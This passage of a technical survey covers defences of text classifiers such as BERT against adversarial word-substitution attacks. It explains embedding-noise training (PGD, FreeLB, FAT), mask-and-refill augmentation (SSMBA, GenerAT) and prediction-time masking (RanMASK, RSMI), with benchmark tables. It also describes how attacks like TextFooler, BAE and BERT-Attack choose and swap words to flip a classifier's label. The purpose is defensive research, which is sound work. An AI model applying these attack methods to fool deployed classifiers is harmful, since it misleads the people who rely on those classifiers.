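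The noise also changed the embeddings. Ordinary training left "bad" as the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words fit the same grammatical slots, but after training with gradient noise it was the nineteenth. When such words are close together, a little noise can make the classifier confuse them, which raises its loss on the noisy copies. The easiest way to reduce that loss is to move the words apart.

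Miyato and colleagues intended the method to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to defend against attacks, since the noisy embeddings correspond to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues later tried embedding noise against HotFlip, it helped much less than training on copies perturbed by HotFlip.

### The distance to the nearest word

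One would expect a modest result, because the noise usually stops well short of any other word's embedding. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the gaps between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, measuring each gap by the largest difference in any coordinate. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour.

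Euclidean distance counts every coordinate, so it is greater than the largest difference in any one coordinate. BERT-tiny's embeddings have 128 coordinates. If the differences in the other 127 are typically a third of the largest, the median distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.4. A bound of 0.1 on the total noise in a 20-word text lets the average word move by about 0.02, or a twentieth of that distance. This estimate combines a measured gap with an assumed spread, and larger models have different embeddings, but a factor of twenty leaves some room for error.

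A synonym attack moves the embedding of each word it changes the full distance to the synonym's embedding. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *SemRoDe* that word-level attacks therefore often exceed the noise bound and reach regions that the classifier did not see in training. Their defence uses texts from existing attacks instead of embedding noise.

### Several steps and a projection

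One step is optimal only if the loss is a sloping plane. Where it curves, the defender can take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used to approximate the inner maximum for images. The version for text is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

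where α is the step size and g(δ_t) is the gradient at the embeddings with the current noise already added. The symbol Π stands for the projection. If the noise has become longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction, and otherwise it does nothing.

Suppose the bound is 0.1, the step size is 0.06, and the noise starts at zero. The first gradient is (0.3, −0.4) again, so the noise becomes (0.036, −0.048). The gradient at that point is (0.4, −0.3), so the second step adds (0.048, −0.036), which gives (0.084, −0.084). Its length is 0.119, which exceeds the bound, so the projection scales it back to (0.071, −0.071).

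Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, and training the classifier on the finished noise requires one more of each. With five steps, each update takes about six times as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, noticed that PGD throws away useful work. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the noise can also compute the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD uses the parameter gradient only after the last step. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", collects it at every step:

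1. Draw a small random noise vector δ₀ for the text.
2. Run the text through the network with the current noise, and run one backward pass for both gradients.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, where K is the number of steps.
4. Move the noise by α along its own gradient and project it back within the bound.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once with the total.

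Written as one rule, with τ as the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y)$$

Here X is the embeddings of the text and y is its label. The classifier learns from K noisy versions of each text at once, as if the batch were K times larger, whereas PGD trains it on only the last version.

The sum stops at index K − 1, so the final noise vector never enters training. Zhu and colleagues used only two steps for four of the eight language tasks in their main comparison, so half the training signal on those tasks came from random noise and half from noise after one gradient step. The original FreeLB therefore trains on fairly weak perturbations.

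Fine-tuning usually includes dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. If the selection changes between steps, each step raises the loss of a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same selection for all K steps. On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, the median accuracy of a large RoBERTa model was 85.61% without noise, 87.14% with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 88.13% with FreeLB and fixed dropout.

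FreeLB, like Miyato and colleagues' method, was designed to improve clean accuracy. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of a large RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are notable because adversarial training had lowered the clean accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another.

Zhu and colleagues also describe their noise as strictly stronger than an attacker who edits text, since it can move embeddings to places no word occupies. That would be true if the noise were unlimited, but it can hardly be true with their bounds, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.6 for a whole text on the eight tasks. An attack that swaps several words moves the text's embeddings further than that.

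### The 2021 benchmark

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT under the same attacks, when it was still largely untested whether this training protects a classifier. They tested two forms of adversarial data augmentation, four kinds of bounded embedding noise (including PGD and FreeLB), two methods that train on the region between a word's synonyms, two that average predictions over many randomly altered versions of the input, and their own variant of FreeLB. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts.

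Besides TextFooler, the attacks were TextBugger, which mixes word swaps with typos, and BERT-Attack, which uses a BERT model to find replacements that fit the sentence. In addition to the limits described earlier, attackers on IMDB could change only 10% of the words because its reviews are long, averaging 208 words.

Li and colleagues did not let any defence use the attackers' synonym sets, and built the two sides' lists from different word vectors. The lists still overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' lists contained 73% of the same synonyms. The test was still fairer than giving both sides one list, which made synonym-based methods look much better. The rule did not affect embedding noise, which uses no list.

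Their variant, FreeLB++, removes the projection and takes many more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. These are the results for AG News, a set of news articles with four topics:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
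| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| RanMASK (averages over masked versions) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

Bounded embedding noise was a weak defence against TextFooler. The best of the four bounded methods reached only 31.8%, below plain adversarial data augmentation. Augmentation had an advantage, because making the copies requires knowing the attack in advance. FreeLB++ doesn't use that knowledge, yet it beat augmentation by 13 points.

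The ranking is different under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK did best and FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, slightly less than ordinary FreeLB at 43.9%. That gap is 21 texts in 1,000, so another sample might reverse it, but there is no sign of the large gain seen under TextFooler. RanMASK loses almost three points of clean accuracy and needs 100 runs of the classifier for every text. Li and colleagues averaged its label scores instead of counting votes, because vote counting deprives the attacker of useful scores and so makes such methods look stronger.

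On IMDB, FreeLB++ came first under all three attacks:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
| SAFER (averages over synonym swaps) | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |

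Ordinary FreeLB also beat augmentation here. Long reviews give an attacker more words to try changing, and a fixed number of altered copies covers a smaller share of the possible texts. Noise from the gradient changes every word's embedding at once, which may be why FreeLB held up better. Even so, TextFooler succeeded on about half of the reviews that the best classifier had labelled correctly.

### Why the number of steps limits the noise

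Removing the projection does not make the noise unlimited. Each step adds a vector of length exactly α, and the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths, so

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert \le \lVert\delta_{t-1}\rVert + \alpha \le \dots \le t\alpha$$

With a step size of 0.03, three steps can produce noise no longer than 0.09, and thirty steps no longer than 0.9. A random start adds its own length to these limits. The noise reaches them only if all the steps point the same way. If every step were perpendicular to the ones before it, thirty steps would produce noise of length 0.16. In FreeLB++, the number of steps therefore limits the noise in place of the norm bound.

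Li and colleagues tested the effect of the bound directly, apparently on AG News:

| Method | Bound | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1, or none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1, or none | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

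A bound of 1 gave the same results as no bound, as expected from the formula when tα is below 1. Loosening the bound greatly improved accuracy under TextFooler for both PGD and FreeLB. Under BERT-Attack, PGD gained 14 points, while FreeLB was about as accurate with the loosest bound as with the tightest. FreeLB's clean accuracy also fell by half a point, so Li and colleagues overstate its results when they conclude that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise with the bound.

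They call 0.01 the usual setting and attribute it to Zhu and colleagues' *FreeLB*. But *FreeLB* uses that value for only one small task, and its bounds for the other eight are at least fifteen times larger. So part of the apparent gain from larger noise may come from comparing it with noise held to an unusually tight bound.

Computing the noise over more steps helps only up to a point. As Li and colleagues raised the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD without a bound and at 30 for FreeLB++, then declined. They attribute this to how much of the space around each text the training explores. With few steps the explored region is small and a strong attack lands outside it, while with too many the noisy embeddings stop resembling the original text and the classifier trains on inputs unlike any it will receive.

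The second half of this account is easy to accept, since at some length the noise must start to destroy the text's meaning and make the old label wrong. The first half is harder to test with these experiments. Each additional step in FreeLB++ both lengthens the noise and adds another noisy version of the text to the training signal, so the gain could come from either. The experiment that loosens the bound is better evidence for the effect of length, because it apparently doesn't add steps.

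### Fast Adversarial Training

Taking thirty steps per update is slow. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, report that even PGD took about two hours per epoch for BERT on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, using one graphics card. To see whether the extra steps were worth the time, they compared the noise from one step with the noise from several for 1,000 reviews, and the signs matched in over 90% of the coordinates. The noise for a given text also kept the same sign between epochs in 77% to 97% of the coordinates.

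Their method, FAT, uses both findings. It takes a single step, and it starts from the direction of the noise that the same text received in the previous epoch:

$$\delta_0 = \frac{U(0,\epsilon_0)\odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\,\frac{g(\delta_0)}{\lVert g(\delta_0)\rVert}$$

Here δ′ is the previous epoch's noise, and U(0, ε₀) gives a random size between 0 and ε₀ for each coordinate. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, n is the number of words, and d is the length of an embedding. Yang and colleagues set ε₀ to 0.05 and ε to 0.2.

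FAT needs two backward passes per text in each epoch, compared with six for five-step PGD, so it can train for 30 epochs in the time PGD needs for 10. The table gives BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | No defence | Five-step PGD | One step, random start | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
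| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 48.3% |

Clean accuracy was the same as without a defence, or up to half a point higher. FAT also raised accuracy on AG News from 0.4% to 26.5% under an attack with full access to the model's gradients.

Differences in the sample or the code could account for part of the gap between PGD and FAT, because Yang and colleagues copied the first two columns from an earlier paper on another defence and ran only the last two themselves, on 800 texts per task. They compared the two starting points in their own runs, where the gain over the random start was 1.5 to 3.5 points under TextFooler. On AG News, the random start did slightly better under the other two attacks.

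Longer training probably explains more. In their tests, accuracy under attack rose quickly over the first epochs, levelled off after about 30 on AG News and QNLI, and fell slightly on IMDB. Reusing each text's noise for a second epoch before recomputing it saves a quarter of the time and lowered the IMDB result only from 70.8% to 68.8%.

Yang and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 1.0, and 0.2 worked best. Li and colleagues found that the most useful length under TextFooler was between 0.1 and 1. The two studies roughly agree, although one took a single step and the other took many. On an IMDB review of 268 words, a length of 0.2 moves the average word by about 0.012. Even if the gradient concentrates the noise on a few important words, most words stay very close to where they started.

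This makes it unlikely that embedding noise works by covering the synonyms an attacker will use. More plausibly, it flattens the loss in its steepest direction. A synonym swap moves the embedding much further than the noise does, but usually partly in that direction, because the attacker chose the swap to raise the loss. A classifier that is less sensitive in that direction loses less confidence with each swap, so the attacker needs more swaps and may run out of permitted changes. The protection should then be weaker against swaps that raise the loss in other ways, which would fit the mixed results under BERT-Attack. Results elsewhere are also mixed, and Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which training with embedding noise did little for robustness.

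### Larger models and partial fine-tuning

Embedding noise takes little compute, which makes it attractive for large language models too. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) proposes it as a substitute for searching for the worst string to append to a prompt, which arguably takes too much compute to repeat during training. The paper's bound applies to each token separately, so the total noise grows with the length of the text.

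Developers who adapt a large model often train only a small part of it, which they call parameter-efficient fine-tuning. LoRA, for instance, leaves the model's weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combined such methods with embedding noise in a study from June 2026. Their rule limits each coordinate instead of the overall length:

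$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The noise moves every coordinate of the embeddings by the same amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With the preferred ε of 0.0001, a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) gives noise of (0.0001, −0.0001). For a 20-word text in BERT, the noise has a total Euclidean length of only about 0.012. If the noise does not raise the loss, the program divides ε by ten and tries again. After three epochs of ordinary training, the classifier trains only on the noisy embeddings.

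Clean accuracy was sensitive to the choice of ε. With 1,000 training questions from Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries in 77 categories, BERT with LoRA reached 72.9% at an ε of 0.0001, compared with 67.4% at 0.00001, 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01. Noise with a limit on its overall length did best at bounds of 0.1 and 1, with about 70%.

Most of the benefit came when training data were scarce. With 5% of the Banking77 training set, noise raised the clean accuracy of BERT with LoRA from 36.3% to 43.3%, but with the full set it made a difference of only 0.2 points. The method of fine-tuning mattered even more. These are the gains in percentage points for DeBERTa on a small part of Banking77, with random word edits as the test:

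| What the defender trains | Clean texts | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA corrections | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Small added modules (adapters) | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| All parameters | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of trainable parameters focuses the adversarial signal, while full fine-tuning overfits to it, but they did not test this explanation. The gains in the table were larger on clean texts than on altered ones, and with LoRA the gap between the two widened by about five to six points. The noise mainly produced a better classifier from little data, much as it did for Miyato and colleagues a decade earlier, and that classifier also got more of the altered texts right.

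Cohen and colleagues tested on texts with random edits like typing mistakes. They did not run TextFooler or any other attack that searches for the classifier's weak points, so their figures are not comparable with the accuracies under attack above.

Based on a two-dimensional plot of embeddings, they picture the noise as a region around each text that contains most word-level edits. At their value of ε, the region is too small for this to be literally true of individual words. In BERT-tiny, even the closest two tokens differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, which is 300 times as far as the noise moves a coordinate.

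Typos fall even further outside the noise bound, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Misspelling "reactivate" as "reactviate" turns one token into three, "react", "via" and "te", none of which is close to the original. On BLESS, a task about how pairs of words are related, DeBERTa with LoRA got 60.7% right when a letter was missing. With embedding noise, it got 60.8%.

For such cases they go back to using gradients to choose real changes to the text. Their hybrid method picks a type of typo at random, tries it at each position in the text, and uses HotFlip's linear estimate to choose the version likely to raise the loss most. Part of each batch gets these typos, and the rest gets embedding noise. Accuracy with a missing letter rose to 65.1%, and with two letters swapped it rose from 56.8% to 62.8%. The hybrid lengthened each LoRA training step from 116 to 171 milliseconds, compared with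 163 for noise alone.

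## Masking words and refilling them with a language model

A masked language model can supply real words that fit the sentence, whereas a synonym set ignores the sentence and embedding noise produces no words. The model learns to predict hidden words from the words around them by training on a large body of text. BERT and RoBERTa were both pretrained this way before anyone fine-tuned them as classifiers.

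The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Pick some of the words in a labelled training text and put a special marker in place of each, so that the text has gaps.
2. Run the text through the masked language model, which gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at each gap.
3. Choose a word for each gap, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities.
4. Add the refilled text to the training set with the original's label.

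Masking and refilling words does not involve the classifier, so the perturbed copies are varied but not necessarily hard for it to classify. Some methods add a step that uses the classifier.

### Refilling one sentence

Take the review "This moving film has superb acting" again, with the label "positive". If the defender hides only "moving", the model sees "This ____ film has superb acting", and "superb" makes praise likely. If the defender hides "superb" too, the model sees "This ____ film has ____ acting" and has no clue to the writer's opinion. These are invented probabilities for the first gap:

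| Word for the first gap | "superb" visible | "superb" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| great | 14% | 8% |
| short | 10% | 11% |
| beautiful | 6% | 4% |
| terrible | 1% | 5% |
| All words that condemn the film | 2% | 15% |

With "superb" visible, a draw might give "This beautiful film has superb acting", which is a good copy. With both words hidden, it might give "This short film has terrible acting", which would enter the training set as a positive review. The model is working correctly here, since the sentence is fluent and plausible for a film review. If each gap independently has a 15% chance of getting a condemning word, about 28% of the copies (1 − 0.85²) will contain at least one. Neutral refills are also a problem, because a sentence like "This short film has live acting" would still be labeled "positive".

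### What each choice costs

The defender has four main choices, and each one trades variety in the copies against the safety of their labels:

| Choice | Safer labels, less variety | More variety, riskier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words hidden | A few | Half or more |
| Positions | Random, so often words like "has" | Where the gradient is largest |
| Word for each gap | The most probable | A random draw from the whole vocabulary |
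| Filter on the results | Strict | None |

It is hard to choose which words to mask. Replacing "has" adds little to the classifier's training, and the language model will usually put "has" back anyway. The gradient can be used to find the words that affect the classifier's loss most, such as "superb", and replacing these makes harder copies. But if the classifier is good, these are also the words that make the label correct, so replacing them can make the label wrong.

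Filling each mask with the most probable word gives the same copy every time, and that word can still be wrong. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may replace "good" with "bad". A part-of-speech check would not catch this, because both words are adjectives.

A sentence encoder like TextFooler's is a common filter for similarity to the original text, but results from the BAE attack give reason to doubt it. One version of BAE only replaces words, while another also inserts new ones beside them. The version with insertions always scored as more similar to the original, yet human readers recovered the original sentiment less often. They did so in 79% to 84% of cases across three sets of texts, compared with 84% to 85% for replacements alone and 90% to 96% for unaltered texts.

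### SSMBA

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) developed mask-and-refill into *SSMBA*, a method for any labelled text. They reason that, within the space of all possible word strings, real texts occupy a small part, which they call a manifold. Corrupting a text moves it off the manifold, and the language model returns it to a slightly different point on it.

The method picks a share of the tokens at random, masks 80% of them, replaces 10% with random words and leaves 10% unchanged, as in the training of masked language models. RoBERTa then refills the text by sampling from its full probability distribution. The method makes five copies of each training text. The defender can keep the original label for the copies or label them with a classifier trained on the originals, which can give either a single label (a hard label) or a probability for each label (a soft label). For example, a good classifier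 might give "This short film has terrible acting" a soft label of 5% positive.

Ng and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary texts from unfamiliar sources, such as reviews of a type of product that the classifier had not seen in training. They tested nine datasets: four of reviews, two of sentence pairs and three of translations. These are the accuracies on unfamiliar sources for the classification tasks, with the four review datasets averaged:

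| Task and model | No copies | Random word edits | Translation and back | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, LSTM | 66.17% | 63.55% | 66.53% | 67.31% |
| Reviews, CNN | 67.63% | 65.65% | 67.89% | 68.33% |
| MNLI sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 80.61% | 80.34% | 80.99% | 82.44% |
| ANLI sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 43.80% | 42.77% | 42.89% | 43.80% |

The gains are between zero and two points on unaltered text. Ng and colleagues did not run attacks such as TextFooler on the trained classifiers. Random edits, which swap in synonyms and insert, delete or reorder words, lowered accuracy in every row. SSMBA also did better than a method that fine-tunes BERT to refill gaps using the label. Including the label should prevent reversals like the one above, but that method scored 66.57% on reviews with the LSTM and 80.34% on MNLI. Training on the copies took about five times as long as training on the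 originals alone.

Ng and colleagues also varied the choices one at a time, using a CNN and reviews of baby products:

- Accuracy on unfamiliar sources was highest with 45% of the tokens corrupted. Even at 95%, the copies did more good than harm.
- Unrestricted draws worked better than draws from the 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 most probable words.
- The size of the refilling model hardly mattered. The gain was 0.73 points with 82 million parameters and 0.78 with 355 million.
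- Soft labels were best once the labelling classifier was accurate enough. With a poor one, keeping the original label was better.

Other tasks needed less corruption. Ng and colleagues chose to corrupt 10% to 60% of tokens for reviews and only 5% to 10% for sentence pairs, although they state at one point that sentiment tasks required less corruption than pairs. Heavy corruption of pairs left the classifier worse than training with no copies. This makes sense, because whether one sentence follows from another can depend on any word in either. For SST2, where the film-review snippets average 11 tokens, the best settings for both networks replaced the original labels with the labelling classifier's.

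### Virtual Data Augmentation

Drawing one word forces an all-or-nothing choice between "excellent" and "dreadful". Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, avoid it by mixing the embeddings of all the likely words. They also leave the text unmasked, so that the model still sees the word it is finding alternatives for and one pass covers every position. The method adds random noise ε from a bell curve to the model's score p for each word, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and averages the embeddings with those weights:

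$$p'_i = \mathrm{softmax}(p_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \hat e = \sum_i p'_i\, e_i$$

The formula makes more sense if p is the model's raw score, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a probability. A softmax over 30,000 numbers between 0 and 1 is almost flat, so every word would end up with nearly the same embedding.

Suppose the model scores "superb" at 4.0, "excellent" at 3.0 and "dreadful" at 1.0, and the noise changes the first two to 3.9 and 3.1. The weights are then 66%, 30% and 4%. If the embeddings are (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (1.5, 1.0), the average is (1.08, 1.90), which is close to "superb" and shifted mostly towards "excellent". "Dreadful" has only a small effect on the average, whereas a random draw could have picked it as the replacement word.

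The copy has no label. The loss combines the classifier's error on the original with the difference between its predictions on the original and on the mixed embeddings. Zhou and colleagues measure this difference in both directions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

They attacked the finished classifiers with BERT-Attack, using 1,000 texts per task, or 300 for the long reviews of Yelp and IMDB. MRPC and QNLI are sentence-pair tasks, and MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the results for BERT:

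| Task | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.7% → 95.9% | 48.7% → 53.3% |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 93.8% | 31.0% → 30.7% |
| AG News | 94.4% → 94.6% | 32.7% → 45.0% |
| MR | 86.8% → 87.8% | 21.0% → 33.9% |
| MRPC | 82.6% → 83.1% | 16.3% → 20.6% |
| QNLI | 90.9% → 91.3% | 34.2% → 41.0% |

The method did not reduce clean accuracy and improved accuracy under attack on every task except IMDB. It also combined well with ordinary adversarial data augmentation. On MR's development texts, accuracy under attack was 21.5% with no defence, 28.7% with adversarial examples added to the training set, 32.6% with mixed embeddings and 38.6% with both.

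Zhou and colleagues tested whether mixing was better than picking a word. On AG News it made little difference, with 46.8% for mixing, 47.8% for the most probable word and 45.9% for a random draw. Mixing without the noise scored 44.5%. On a second task mixing scored 20.6%, while the two ways of picking a word scored 16.0% and 14.9%, slightly worse than no defence at 16.3%. The paper calls this task QNLI, but the baseline figures match those given elsewhere in the paper for MRPC. If the task is MRPC, that would explain why picking a word did poorly, because one new word can easily make two sentences stop meaning the same thing, and the training would then push the classifier to ignore the change.

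### A generator that receives the classifier's gradient

In the methods so far, nothing steers the refills towards words that the classifier finds hard. Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, add this steering with a method called GenerAT. They use DeBERTa-v3, whose makers trained two networks together. One, the generator, fills gaps in a text. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell which words the generator has replaced. Developers normally discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator as a classifier, but Zhao and Mao keep both and have them share one table of embeddings. For each batch, GenerAT does the following:

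1. Run the original text through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss at the embeddings.
2. Turn the gradient into noise of a fixed size, ε, with the gradient's sign in each coordinate.
3. Hide a random share of the words and give the generator the masked text with the noise added to its embeddings.
4. Draw a word for each gap from the generator's probabilities. In the paper's illustration, "I like this funny movie" becomes "I enjoy this funny film".
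5. Update the classifier on the original and the copy together.

The noise shifts the generator's representation of the sentence in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, so the words it proposes should also tend to raise the loss. The effect is indirect, and GenerAT does not check that the finished copy is harder to classify than the original. But it avoids the hundreds of queries per text that search-based attacks need.

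The loss in step 5 has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{detect}} + 4\,L_{\text{match}}$$

The first part is the usual loss on the original. The second penalises the classifier for failing to tell which words in the copy are replacements, so the copy gives a training signal for every word, not just one for the whole text. The third is the two-way divergence between the predictions on the original and the copy, as in Virtual Data Augmentation.

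Zhao and Mao tested on AdvGLUE, a benchmark that combines 14 kinds of attack on five tasks and includes examples written by people. Human annotators had checked the altered texts. GenerAT averaged 80.1%, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier training method in the comparison and 70.1% for ChatGPT at the time. Most of the lead over the earlier methods came from the starting model. They used BERT, which averaged 41.8% in its large version with ordinary fine-tuning, while DeBERTa-v3 averaged 66.9%. GenerAT's own contribution was about 13 points:

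| Training of DeBERTa-v3 | Average accuracy on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.9% |
| With gradient-guided copies and matched predictions | 71.1% |
| With detection of replaced words | 73.7% |
| With all of these | 80.1% |

Zhao and Mao's ablation removes the shared gradient and the matching of predictions together, so it is unclear how much the gradient alone adds to plain mask-and-refill. They also appear to have chosen some settings based on results on AdvGLUE itself, which tends to inflate a method's scores.

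GenerAT kept 75.6% accuracy on IMDB and 44.0% on AG News under the TextFooler attack. The best other defences in the comparison kept 54.3% and 42.4%, but those figures come from other papers and used BERT or RoBERTa. Zhao and Mao give no TextFooler result for an undefended DeBERTa-v3. Training on one graphics card took 17 minutes for the smallest task and nearly 44 hours for the largest.

GenerAT does not filter out altered texts whose meaning has changed. Zhao and Mao omitted such a filter for speed, and because the right similarity threshold differed between datasets and took human effort to set. In one of their examples, from a task about whether two questions are duplicates, both questions ask about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station. The altered version moves the death in the first question to Mars. The questions are no longer duplicates, yet the third part of the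 loss would push the classifier to answer as before.

### Attacks that use the same kind of model

Attackers also use masked language models. BAE ranks words by importance as TextFooler does, then masks them one at a time, starting with the most important. BERT generates 50 candidate words for each gap, which BAE then filters. If any remaining candidate makes the classifier err, BAE uses it. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the correct label's probability most.

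In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) leave the text unmasked for the same reason as Virtual Data Augmentation. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the model may well propose "dog". For sentiment tasks, they also use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms from the model's suggestions, since the model doesn't distinguish them from synonyms. On AG News, their attack cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, using 213 queries per text and changing 15.4% of the words. TextFooler cut it to 12.5%, using 357 queries and changing 22.0% of the words.

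The candidates therefore come from the same place in attack and defence, and what differs is how each method selects among them:

| Method | Positions | Selection of the word |
|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | Random | Random draw |
| Virtual Data Augmentation | All | None, because it averages the candidates |
| GenerAT | Random | Random draw, tilted by the classifier's gradient |
| BAE and BERT-Attack | Most important first | By the effect of each candidate on the classifier |

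A defender could use either attack to make copies, but would then pay for the queries, about 454 per IMDB review for BERT-Attack.

A refilling model from the same family as the classifier may also produce copies that are too easy for it. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE's replacements did more damage than TextFooler's to a CNN on all four sentiment tasks, but less damage to BERT on all four. They suggest that the BERT proposing the words shares too much of its original training with the BERT classifier to disturb it. They did not test this explanation, but a defender could guard against the problem by refilling with a different model.

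### Masking at prediction time

Some defences mask words after training, in every text the classifier receives. They resemble augmentation but change the input instead of the training set.

RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hides a random share of the input words many times over, classifies each masked version and combines the answers. The classifier is trained on masked texts so that it can handle the gaps. The masking is meant to hide most of the attacker's changes in most versions. For example, if an attacker changes 5 words of a 43-word news text and RanMASK keeps only 4 words at random, about 60% of the versions contain none of the changed words. Zeng and colleagues could guarantee that the predicted label would stay the same under any change of five words for more than half of the AG News texts, and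 under any change of two words for more than half of the SST2 texts.

Hiding this many words lowers accuracy on ordinary text. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden, the rate used for the five-word guarantee. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK also needs a carefully tuned masking rate to do well under attack. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

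MaskPure is the method most similar to mask-and-refill augmentation. It hides 30% of the incoming words, refills them with a BERT fine-tuned on texts from the same task, and classifies 11 versions produced this way. The classifier needs no adversarial training. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 16.5% without a defence, 53.5% when MaskPure averaged the scores of the 11 versions, and 84.0% when it returned only the winning label. Most of the gain from 53.5% to 84.0% probably comes from withholding the scores, since the refilling is the same in both cases.

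*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) presents RSMI, which adds random noise inside the network and masks the words with the largest gradients, on the theory that an attacker has probably changed them. The correct label of an incoming text is unknown, so RSMI computes the gradients from the classifier's own prediction. It raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 16.8% to 63.2% on AG News and from 5.9% to 56.4% on IMDB, compared with 54.9% and 32.0% for adversarial data augmentation.

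Moon and colleagues also took out the noise and compared gradient-chosen gaps with random ones. For random gaps, they averaged the classifier's scores over up to 50 masked versions of each text. The table gives the attack success rate:

| Words hidden | Random, one version | Random, 50 versions averaged | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65% | 100% | 96.55% |
| 3 | 70.05% | 92.76% | 90.81% |
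| 5 | 68.35% | 96.26% | 80.72% |

Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking resisted attacks largely because its scores were noisy. The gaps fall in different places on each query, so the score changes even when the attacker's text does not, and the attack treats these chance changes as effects of its own edits. Random masking looks like the best defence with one random version per query, but when scores are averaged over several versions, the attack succeeds almost every time. Gradient-chosen gaps give the same result on every query, so their advantage at five words is more likely to be real, although four in five attacks still succeeded.

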